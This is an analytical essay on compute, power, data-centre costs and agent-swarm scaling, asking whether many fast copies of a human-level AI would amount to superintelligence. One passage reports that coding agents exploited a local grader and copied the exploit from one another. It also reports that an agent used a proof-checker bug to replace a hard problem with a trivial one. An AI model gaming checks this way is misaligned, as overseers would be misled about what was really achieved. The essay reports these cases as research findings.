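Even if Cannell is right, the conclusion about a short interval doesn't follow, because efficiency limits what a machine can do per watt, and its owner can supply more watts. Participants in the discussion under DaemonicSigil's post made this point, and one suggested building more GPUs. Cannell answered in 2023 that Nvidia did not yet make a million high-end GPUs a year, so growth by several orders of magnitude would take time. By the end of 2025, Epoch AI counted 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips.

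Cannell's own figures also imply that machines could far outdo people. A brain-like machine running a thousand times as fast as a brain would use a thousand times the power, about 10 kilowatts, but do a thousand times as much thinking, so the energy per thought would stay the same. The 946-megawatt site could run about 95,000 such machines. For existing hardware, Cannell estimated a kilowatt or less per brain-sized agent and thought that the world could support billions of them "without dramatically increasing total world power production". That is too optimistic for today's grids, because a billion agents at a kilowatt each would need a terawatt, most of the generating capacity of the United States. At the 10 watts each that Cannell eventually expects, a billion agents would need 10 gigawatts.

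### Claims that AI needs too much power

In 2015, the physicist Lawrence Krauss calculated that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of the power humanity used. The brain uses about 10 watts, so computers had to become about a trillion times more energy-efficient to match it. Krauss expected this to take 40 doublings of three years each, or about 120 years.

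Sandberg wrote *Energetics of the brain and AI* in reply. The average computer of the time used about 25 billionths of a joule per operation, so Krauss's 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, more than nearly all estimates for the brain. The average also included many old and inefficient machines. The Titan X, a good graphics card of the day, used 0.04 billionths of a joule per operation, which would have cut Krauss's figure to 16 gigawatts. Today's B300 systems would need about 180 megawatts for the same number of operations, partly because they work with less precise numbers. At Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, they would need 440 watts.

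Sandberg's main point was that a machine need not work the way a brain does. Sorting a thousand items takes a person an hour and a computer microseconds, because the computer works on a compact representation while the person handles each item with slow, general-purpose conscious thought. Sorting is a narrow task, so in 2016 it was weak evidence about intelligence in general. The evidence is much stronger now that a model can write software using about as much power as one or two brains. Sandberg concluded only that energy gives no reassuring reason to think human-level AI impossible, and that conclusion has held up.

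Stiefel and Coggan took up the opposite case with what they call the Erasi equation:

$$E_{ASI} = E_{brain} \times f \times G \times s$$

Here *E<sub>brain</sub>* is the power of one brain, *f* is how many times less efficient a computer is, *G* is the number of people the superintelligence has to match, and *s* is how far it has to surpass them. The paper uses 12 watts for *E<sub>brain</sub>* and 2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> for *f*. It uses 3 for *s* because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If *G* is all 8 billion people, the equation gives 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> watts, trillions of times the generating capacity of the United States. If *G* is one person, it gives 970 terawatts, about 800 times that capacity.

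The value of *f* comes from the Blue Brain Project, which simulates brain tissue in fine biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts for more than 8 hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million mouse neurons. Scaled up to a human brain, the simulation would draw 2.7 gigawatts and still run about 30,000 times slower than real time. Stiefel and Coggan say that 2.7 gigawatts is 9 × 10<sup>8</sup> times as much as a brain uses, but dividing by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10<sup>8</sup>, so their *f* is four times too high. The error doesn't matter much, because correcting it lowers the figure for one person to about 240 terawatts, which is still 200 times American capacity.

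Stiefel and Coggan grant that a machine doesn't have to copy the brain's biology, but they say it must do the same amount of computation, which they measure by how much a biological simulation requires. Byrnes' pocket calculator example applies here too, because Landauer's limit shows that the simulation does far more computation than the brain. By their figures, simulating one second of a whole human brain's thought would take 1.46 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second for 8 hours, or 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in total. Under Landauer's limit, a 20-watt brain can erase at most 6.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits in that second. Unless the brain computes reversibly, which nobody in this debate proposes, at least 98% of the simulation's operations reproduce chemistry and physics that the brain doesn't use to compute.

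Their equation is still useful with other inputs. The table keeps the factor of 3 but replaces 12 watts times *f* with the power that B300 systems would need to match one brain. The middle column uses a group of 20,000, in line with Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence.

| Estimate of one brain | To surpass 1 person | 20,000 experts | 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second | 13 watts | 260 kilowatts | 110 gigawatts |
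| 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second | 1.3 kilowatts | 26 megawatts | 11 terawatts |
| 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second | 130 kilowatts | 2.6 gigawatts | 1,100 terawatts |
| Blue Brain simulation, corrected | 240 terawatts | 5 million terawatts | 2 trillion terawatts |

On Carlsmith's middle estimate, a machine three times as capable as 20,000 experts would need only a small part of Colossus 2. At the top of the range, it would need about twice the whole site. Stiefel and Coggan's pessimism is supported across most of the range only in the last column, which is for a machine that outthinks all of humanity at once. The table assumes that the right software exists and that thinking power can simply be added together.

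Others have shared the pessimism. *AHaH Computing* scaled up an IBM simulation of a cortex the size of a cat's and estimated that a human one would need more than 7 gigawatts. That estimate has the same weakness as the Blue Brain figure. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* argues instead that AI already needs exponentially more energy for very small gains. This is a fair criticism of training, since training GPT-4 took about 39 times as much energy as training GPT-3. But once a model has a given ability, the price of using that ability falls about 13-fold a year, by Roodman and Bye's estimate, and the price has to cover the electricity.

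### What the electricity costs

Even a computer far less efficient than the brain can be worth running. One that used ten thousand times as much power as a brain would draw 200 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $16 an hour, much less than an hour of a good engineer's time. Evolution had to make the brain energy-efficient because food was scarce and the brain already takes most of an infant's energy. A newborn's brain uses about 87% of the energy its body uses at rest, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. A company that runs AI can buy more power as long as the work is worth more than the electricity costs.

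Electricity is also a small part of what AI costs. Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2's capacity at 946 megawatts and its capital cost at $35.8 billion, or $7.2 billion a year over five years. Running at full capacity, with 40% extra for cooling, the site would use 11.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $930 million, or about 11% of the combined yearly cost of the site and its power.

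## The cost and time of building more computing capacity

A developer that had just built a human-level AI could give it more computing capacity in three ways, which differ mainly in how long they take.

| Way to add capacity | Time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moving existing machines to it | Hours to days | Someone else has to give them up |
| Making its software more efficient | Weeks to months | How many savings researchers can find |
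| Building data centres, power supply and chip factories | One to five years | Money, grid connections and factory output |

If superintelligence followed human-level AI within weeks or months, construction begun after the first human-level AI would finish too late to help. The extra capacity would have to come from machines moved from other work, better software, and sites already being built that opened during that time. The amount of building already under way therefore matters even for a fast transition.

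### Moving machines

A company can switch its own machines to other work by stopping one program and loading another. Renting machines from someone else can be nearly as quick. Google Cloud takes reservations as little as six hours ahead, according to Epoch AI, and cloud companies often rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips for weeks at a time. In a much larger deal in 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

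That deal appears in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which also estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Even if OpenAI had taken over all the others, its capacity would have grown only seven- to tenfold. It could get a similar increase for research without renting more chips by raising research's share of its own from a tenth to all of them, but that would leave none to serve its customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's customers have already had outages because capacity has not kept up with demand.

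Bostrom expected hardware to be one of the easier things to add, since a project might increase its computing power by orders of magnitude just by buying more. A participant in the reading group behind *Superintelligence 6* objected that if hardware was cheap and helpful, the project would already have been using a lot of it before its AI reached human level. The objection has held up well, since the leading developers already buy nearly all the chips they can get, leaving no large unused stock for the first human-level AI to run on. But they use many of those chips for training and for serving weaker models, and could reassign them the day a better model was ready.

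### Better software

More efficient software has the same effect as more chips, and it reaches every machine as soon as the operator installs it. Genewein and colleagues cite efficiency gains of three- to sixfold a year, mostly from many small changes. At that rate, the same machines can do twice as much every five to eight months.

If a developer that used a tenth of its chips for research moved all of them to research, and then had one ordinary year of progress in algorithms, it would have 30 to 60 times as much effective compute for research without any new buildings. This estimate is probably somewhat too high, because some improvements only help models trained from scratch. It would be too low if the AI itself sped up the search for better algorithms.

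### What a gigawatt costs

The industry now measures large projects in gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The other $14 billion is about a third of the total, which matches the share that the investment firm Bernstein estimates for mechanical and electrical systems in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Bernstein gives 6% of the total to generators and turbines, 5% to transformers and 4% to backup power supplies. Applied to Epoch AI's total, those shares come to about $2.6 billion, $2.2 billion and $1.8 billion per gigawatt.

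| Part | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $30 billion |
| Generators, transformers and backup power | $6.6 billion |
| Buildings, cooling, construction labour and land | $7.4 billion |
| **Total to build** | **$44 billion** |
| Electricity, per year | $0.6 to $1.3 billion |

Newer chips have raised the price a little. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate from Foxconn, which assembles servers, for Vera Rubin, the generation of Nvidia systems after the GB300. A gigawatt takes up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion, which leaves about $15 billion for everything else. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information.

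S&P Global (2026) gives a much lower range, $25 billion to $30 billion. Part of the difference may come from what each estimate counts toward a gigawatt. Epoch AI's figure drops to about $30 billion if the gigawatt includes power for cooling and other overheads, because that leaves power for fewer servers.

The two electricity figures also depend on assumptions. The lower one follows from Epoch AI's cost model, in which servers use 71% of their capacity on average and power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Foxconn's $1.3 billion is about what a gigawatt running at full load all year would cost at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

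### How long construction takes

In most of the United States, the shell of a data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build. Lovely (2026) reports in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* that the wait for power averages four years. Yet Epoch AI's satellite images and permits show large sites reaching a gigawatt between 1 and 3.6 years after construction starts, though some of those dates were still projections in 2025. Both can be true because developers can apply for a grid connection long before they clear any land, buy a site that already has one, or install their own generators. xAI finished the first Colossus in 122 days.

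Completion dates can slip. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be fully running by September 2027. A year later, it had moved its estimate to the second quarter of 2028.

Chip factories take longer. Epoch AI estimates that upgrading an existing factory takes about two years, since the specialised equipment alone takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. It estimates that building a new factory for the most advanced chips takes four to five years.

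### The scale reached in 2026

Colossus 2 led Epoch AI's ranking of AI data centres in September 2026, with 946 megawatts. By 6 November, Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had passed it with 1,037 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was third with 824. Epoch AI's later, higher estimate for Colossus 2 would put it back in first place. The largest sites under construction are about twice that size.

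| Site | Planned server power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 megawatts | 2028 |
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 megawatts | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 megawatts | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 megawatts | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 megawatts | 2027 |

The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued from New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts, the record would reach about 3,600 megawatts by spring 2028, well above anything in the table. Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has started, so a faster project could appear, but it would have to start soon. Computing capacity grows faster than power because chips keep improving, and the single-site record for it has doubled every seven months.

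Five companies plan to spend as much as $828 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which owns xAI. At Foxconn's price, that would pay for almost 18 gigawatts, although some of the money goes to other things. Quartz reports that the first four companies spent $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, so their spending nearly doubled in 2025 and could nearly double again in 2026 under these plans.

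Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports even larger long-term commitments at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle: $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other orders. Some of the leases run for 30 years and some of the orders are unrelated to data centres, so the total is a poor guide to spending in any one year. But it does show that much of the capacity for the next few years is already on order, whether or not anyone builds a human-level AI in that time.

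### The price of an hour of AI labour

Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, including the return its investors expect. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is 97 cents an hour for each kilowatt of server capacity. The cost of an hour of AI labour depends on how much power each copy of the AI needs. The table compares several cases with an engineer who costs an employer $180,000 a year, or $100 an hour for 1,800 working hours.

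| One copy | Power | Cost per hour | How many times cheaper than the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent in Artificial Analysis' test | 38 watts | 4 cents | 2,700 |
| Kimi K2.6 on typical coding work | 44 watts | 4 cents | 2,300 |
| Kimi K2.6 with very long contexts | 520 watts | 50 cents | 200 |
| An AI that needs 100 times Kimi's compute | 4.4 kilowatts | $4.30 | 23 |
| A brain equivalent at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second | 43 kilowatts | $42 | 2.4 |

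A copy would have to draw about 103 kilowatts, as much as 5,000 brains, before it cost as much as the engineer.

These are the owner's costs, and customers pay more. At GPT-5.6 Sol's standard price of $20 per million output tokens, a copy that writes 80 tokens a second for an hour costs $5.76, plus a charge for what it reads. Apple's reported allowance of $300 a day would pay for one copy of Claude Opus 4.7 to write around the clock. That is $12.50 an hour, an eighth of the engineer's cost.

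An hour of a copy's work is also not yet worth an hour of an engineer's, because someone has to check it. If the engineer spent ten minutes checking each hour of output, that would cost $17, more than the hour of the copy's time. A human-level AI that needed less checking would therefore save its owner more money than cheaper chips would.

If such an AI appeared suddenly, companies with work worth $100 an hour would compete for chips that could do it for $4.30, and rents would rise well above cost until enough new chips arrived. Something like this has already begun on a small scale. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

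### How the AI could pay for its own expansion

If each copy needs 4.4 kilowatts, a one-gigawatt site could run about 227,000 copies. Together they would work 2 billion hours a year, the same as 1.1 million full-time employees. If the owner sold those hours at $20 each, a fifth of the engineer's cost, the site would bring in $40 billion a year. After $8.5 billion in yearly costs, about $31 billion would be left, enough to buy another gigawatt at Foxconn's price every eighteen months. If half the hours went unsold, earning enough for another gigawatt would take about four years.

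The owner needn't wait for profits, because lenders will pay for construction in return for a share of future revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt that finances a building programme Anthropic announced when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Of this, $34.5 billion is for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments help repay the debt.

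Broadcom, which profits from sales of these chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 8.5% interest on the other $4.5 billion, which had no such protection, compared with 5.75% on the largest part of the protected debt. Anthropic's revenue had passed $47 billion a year by May 2026, so the loans look sound so far. A developer with a human-level AI could presumably borrow much more.

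### Reasons to expect a slowdown

The largest companies are running out of their own cash. Their capital spending has been growing about 70% a year while the cash from their operations grows about 23%, according to Epoch AI estimates reported by The Next Web (2026). Epoch AI expected spending to overtake cash in the third quarter of 2026, and in that quarter all of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count except Microsoft did spend more than they took in. If both trends continued for two years from the crossing point, spending would be nearly twice the companies' cash from operations, and they would have to borrow or raise the rest. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value on 30 October, partly because investors were nervous about this spending and partly because Intel gave a poor forecast.

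Longer construction times may also slow investment. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors expand in stages, waiting to see what each stage earns, and that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to that wait. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. The leading developers show little sign of slowing yet. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. But Epoch AI calculates that once OpenAI and Anthropic have most of the world's chips, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year for their compute to grow fourfold a year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion of spending in 2027.

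Shortages of memory chips, slow permits and a lack of workers could all delay construction. Only three companies supply most of the world's memory chips, and New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that tight supply has given them unusual power over prices. Local opponents can hold up permits, and federal environmental reviews in the United States averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018. The 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene employs more than 5,000 people, and *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that 100 gigawatts at that rate would require 417,000 workers, compared with 800,000 electricians in the country.

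### Whether higher returns would solve it

All these forecasts assume that AI will keep earning roughly what it earns now, which is the best objection to them. If a copy cost $4.30 an hour to run and did work worth $100 an hour, companies could pay far more for memory, workers and power and still make a profit. GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, implies that the best amount to invest in AI today is already $25 trillion. Epoch AI calls that result dubious, largely because nobody knows what the returns will be, but a working human-level AI would remove much of this doubt.

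*Thoughts on the AI buildout* also cautions against underestimating how much supply can grow when buyers pay enough. Higher pay would draw electricians from other building work, and 417,000 people is about 5% of America's 8 million construction workers. Higher prices could also persuade other users to give up chips and grid connections.

Money does less to shorten delays in chip production. Buyers can outbid one another for this year's chips, but supply won't grow until manufacturers add equipment. At the usual pace, a chip factory ordered on the day the first human-level AI appeared would reach full production four or five years later. AI and robots might eventually speed up construction, though Epoch AI considers this very speculative.

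## Whether more and faster human-level minds amount to superintelligence

Suppose a developer had a program with a typical person's abilities and enough chips to run a few million copies at ten times human speed. Those copies would be an enormous workforce, but they would amount to a superintelligence only if together they could do things that no group of people can.

Groups of people are already far more capable than their members. A company of engineers can design an airliner, which no single engineer could do. Genewein and colleagues argue that even if no single AI ever got past human level, companies and markets made up of AIs might outperform human ones, because an owner can enlarge such a group at any time by starting more copies, and the copies can exchange far more information than people can. They leave open whether these groups could handle only a fairly narrow set of kinds of problem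 or most of research and development.

But companies and research fields have the same advantage over individuals, and the test for superintelligence compares the AI with those groups. So it isn't enough for a million copies to beat one person.

### A dog's mind at high speed

The best-known objection, from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, is that superhuman intelligence takes more than speed. In the 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. *Complexity no Bar to AI* has a similar example with an ant. Given billions of years and galaxies of notebooks, an ant could perhaps work out human civilization, but the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant, and it is hard to see how the ant would have learned to use them.

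Both examples show that speed can't supply an ability that a mind lacks altogether. A dog has no language, so it would start its thousandth year roughly where it started its first. People write down what they learn and build on it, and over a thousand years they have reached insights that nobody had at the start. A human-level AI could do the same, so the dog example is weak evidence about what such an AI could do with more time.

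The objection is stronger against copies of a typical person. Much of the progress of the past thousand years came from unusually able people. If ability follows a bell curve, the most able person in a million is almost five standard deviations above the average, and a million copies of an average mind would include no one like that. This is less of a problem for AI for two reasons. The earliest human-level systems will be very uneven, and Genewein and colleagues expect them to be superhuman at many tasks already. Also, once training has turned one copy into an expert, the owner can replace the others with copies of that expert.

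### Why each extra copy adds less

Copies that work separately often duplicate each other's work. Suppose a problem has one good approach and each copy has a 1% chance of trying it. With 100 copies, the chance that at least one tries it is 63%. With 500 it is over 99%, so more copies add almost nothing.

Copies of one model also share its blind spots. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of solving each of 60% of the problems in a list, and no chance of solving the rest. One copy per problem would solve 0.6% of the list, 100 copies per problem would solve 38%, and 500 would solve nearly 60%, but even a million could not solve more than 60%. Groups of people share fewer blind spots because their members have different training and experience. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far a group of near-identical models can benefit from diversity. The specialists in today's AI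 teams are often the same model with different instructions.

Copies can avoid repeating work by talking to one another, but talking takes time. The 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run each wrote about 41 tokens a second, or about 410,000 in total. An agent reading all of it would have filled a million-token context in under three seconds. Agents in large groups therefore have to work from summaries or read the output of only a few others, and they miss some information either way.

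Some steps in a task also have to wait for others. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks as networks of steps linked by these dependencies. However many agents work on such a task, they can't finish it sooner than its longest chain of dependent steps allows. If that chain makes up a tenth of the work, a group can finish at most ten times as fast as one agent.

Economists combine these losses into one number, λ (lambda), which they call the "stepping on toes" parameter. In its simplest form, *k* copies together achieve as much as one copy working

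$$k^{\lambda}$$

times as long. If λ is 1, nothing is lost, and if it is 0, the extra copies are useless. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated λ for teams of AI agents in the essay *Swarm Scaling*, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, summarizes. Ord found that ten times as many agents achieve three to five times as much, so λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. For example, a team of four used twice as many tokens as a single agent to get the same result, but could in theory finish in half the time.

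| Copies | Work done if λ = 0.5 | Work done if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 630 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 16,000 |

At the lower value, a million copies would waste 99.9% of their effort but still do a thousand years of one copy's work in a year, if the formula holds for groups that large, which it may not. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that forecasts usually model how quickly technology produces more research effort, but not how quickly it improves our ability to use a lot of effort at once.

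### Group against group

People step on one another's toes as well, so λ reduces what the twenty thousand experts in Genewein and colleagues' test can do. The copies have to match their ten years of work in one. If the copies are as good as the experts and lose as much to coordination, the number needed is

$$k = 20{,}000 \times \left(\frac{10}{\text{speed} \times \text{hours}}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

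where speed and hours are multiples of the human figures. Nonstop work multiplies hours by 4.9. In the table's last column, the experts lose less to coordination than the copies do, because their different backgrounds help them avoid repeating one another's work.

| How the copies work | λ = 0.5 for both | λ = 0.7 for both | 0.5 for copies, 0.7 for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed, human hours | 2 million | 540,000 | 105 million |
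| Human speed, nonstop | 83,000 | 55,000 | 4.4 million |
| Ten times human speed, nonstop | 830 | 2,100 | 44,000 |

Speed matters much more here than the number of copies. Doubling every copy's speed doubles the group's work, but at a λ of 0.5, doubling the work by adding copies takes four times as many. Bostrom also ranks speed above numbers. OpenAI's chips could serve between 2.4 million and 39 million of today's coding agents, so only the figure of 105 million is clearly too high, if an expert-level copy needs no more computing than those agents.

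The calculation assumes that all work is interchangeable, so that enough hours will solve any problem. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, disputes this. Naam accepts that more agents finish many jobs sooner, but finds that they do much less to help a group solve harder problems. On hard problems, the gains often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, as they do in the example of the blind spots. Naam finds it hard to see how even billions of copies of today's models could keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems, but concedes that experimental data is limited.

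### What teams of agents have achieved

Experiments so far partly support both sides. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents with no assigned roles share notes through a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team of *k* communicating agents succeeded as often as 4*k* agents working separately, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. Teams also reliably solved some tasks that no single agent could solve, which contradicts the strictest version of the claim that more agents add only speed.

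Teams of four also did well on two research-like problems. In the first, which was to pack shapes made of squares as tightly as possible, the team scored 0.922, compared with 0.893 for the best of four separate agents and 0.894 for the previous record. The second was to write the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with high accuracy. The team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human entry and 3,160 for the separate agents.

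These results don't conflict with Ord's λ, because Park and colleagues compared teams with agents that could not communicate, while Ord compared teams with one agent that works for longer. In both packing and compression, agents can also see at once from a score whether an idea worked. Park and colleagues warn that separate agents may do better when there is no clear measure of progress, or too little compute.

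A better model can help far more than a team of weaker ones. The teams in the puzzle experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and solved at most 8% of the tasks. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the benchmark's standard version, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but closing the gap would take a very large number of Sonnets on any reasonable conversion.

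Communication can also do harm. Bakker (2026), in *Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely*, gave 32 coding agents a hard optimization problem and varied only how many of the others' attempts each could see. When every agent saw everything, they copied the best program so far, even if it was only slightly better. More than half of them settled on versions of the same program, about twice as quickly as when each agent saw only three or six others. After the fully connected groups stalled, the sparsely connected groups improved 5 to 16 times as much as the fully connected ones on hidden tests.

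Bad ideas spread in the same way. In all four fully connected runs, an agent found a way to exploit the local grader and nearly all the others copied it, so over 90% of the late gains were worthless on the hidden tests. Sparse connections stopped this in 12 of 13 runs. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar case where agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents warned their peers, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

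Bakker ran each arrangement only three or four times, because every run took some 32 million output tokens. Still, the same agents with the same budget did far better in one arrangement than in another, so λ depends partly on how the agents are organized, which can improve. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, reports that the coding company Cursor had an old and a new swarm write the database program SQLite from scratch. The new one coordinated better and reached similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Cursor sells coding agents, so it had a reason to publish good news. But Mollick (2026), in *The Dot and the Swarm*, came to a similar view. Mollick, who teaches managers, had expected that people would have to design teams of agents as carefully as they design companies, but found that the models learned to organize the work themselves.

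*Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) cautions against the common inference that, because humanity is collectively intelligent, agents who socialize will become collectively superintelligent. Human groups also produce collective stupidity, and Bakker's herds illustrate how copies might do so too.

### Advantages that today's teams barely use

Agents in these experiments cooperate roughly as people do, by reading what others have written. Identical copies could cooperate more closely, because they can pool what they learn directly, without putting it into words. An owner can run a copy through many lifetimes' worth of recorded experience to make it a specialist, start a thousand copies of that specialist when needed, and stop them when the job is done. Genewein and colleagues also imagine an AI chief executive that talks to each employee. Human organizations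 need layers of managers because one person can listen to only a few others, but an AI organization might need hardly any.

Most current systems can't do much of this, because developers freeze a model's parameters before releasing it and the copies keep only notes of what they learn afterwards. Continual learning, in which a model keeps improving as it works, is still an open research problem. If researchers solve it, the measured values of λ could prove too low. But closer sharing would also make the copies more alike, which Bakker's results suggest is a disadvantage.

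### More time to think

A faster mind can think longer about a problem before a deadline, so the gains from longer thinking suggest how much speed helps. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, more than two thirds of the improvement in early reasoning models came from letting them think for longer. Developers could not repeat that increase in thinking time without far more chips, so analysts began to expect slower progress. But progress has since sped up, as measured by METR's time horizons.

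Ord has argued more broadly that adding computing power is a very inefficient way to improve AI models. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2025, Ord said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. If compute grows tenfold a year, that is one halving every six years. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord added in February 2026 that gains which depend on exponentially growing inputs can't continue forever. Such gains must end eventually, but a small drop in error can come with a large gain in usefulness. Since early 2025, the tasks that the best models can do have grown from two hours long to about a week, while the models' compute has grown far less than a millionfold.

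Chess engines show the same shrinking returns. Each doubling of an engine's thinking time makes it stronger, but adds fewer rating points than the last. Suppose for illustration that the first doubling adds 100 points and each later one adds 10% less than the one before. The first doubling would let the engine score 64% against the same engine without the extra time. Ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much thinking time, would add 651 points and raise the score to 98%. All further doublings together would add only another 349. In this example, a thousandfold increase is therefore decisive even though its last doublings add little.

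Science has no known ceiling like the one in chess, where nobody can do better than perfect play and the best engines are close enough to it that they mostly draw. Scientific problems do get harder, and solving many of them exactly would take impossible amounts of computing. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that good approximations are often enough. For example, finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is an intractable problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the best possible.

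Genewein and colleagues write that giving a current model more compute to think for longer brings its performance to a plateau fairly quickly. They don't expect today's methods of longer thinking to take a human-level AI to superintelligence, and they see more promise in scaling up groups of AIs.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is the best test so far, because AI systems have worked on it in large numbers and the results are easy to check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Many include proofs in Lean, as Genewein and colleagues note. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each,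 according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with important consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December analysis by LessWrong contributor djbinder, examined the 100 open problems that papers mention most. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of them in six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. That is at least 68 times the earlier average rate.

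Much of the breadth comes from scale. Separate problems are ideal for copies of a model because no copy has to wait for another or read its notes. Across a list of problems, λ is therefore close to 1, and twice as many copies can attempt twice as many problems until the suitable ones run out. This makes the number of manuscripts a poor measure of the model's intelligence.

The depth came mostly from better models. As Patel recounts, the models of 2024 could barely solve any problem in a high-school mathematics competition. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they began to settle open problems. If a model has no real chance at a problem, neither do a million copies of it. The Navier–Stokes run needed both many copies and a better model, since it used 10,000 agents and OpenAI was still improving the model while they worked. To separate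 the two effects cleanly, one would have to give an older model the same problems and the same compute.

AI probably already comes close to meeting the definition of superintelligence for proving theorems, which would mean outdoing a whole field in a small fraction of the time. But the definition requires this across virtually all tasks, and mathematicians do more than prove theorems.

### Asking questions and forming concepts

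In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord argues that the deepest work in mathematics lies outside proof. There are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would therefore never reach the important ones by going through them all. It would have to go almost straight to the good questions, as human mathematicians somehow do.

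More copies and more speed barely help when a search has too many possibilities to check one by one. A line of 80 characters, each chosen from 50 symbols, can be written in about 10<sup>136</sup> ways. A million copies, each running a million times as fast, would reduce the search by a factor of 10<sup>12</sup>, leaving the equivalent of 10<sup>124</sup> lines to check.

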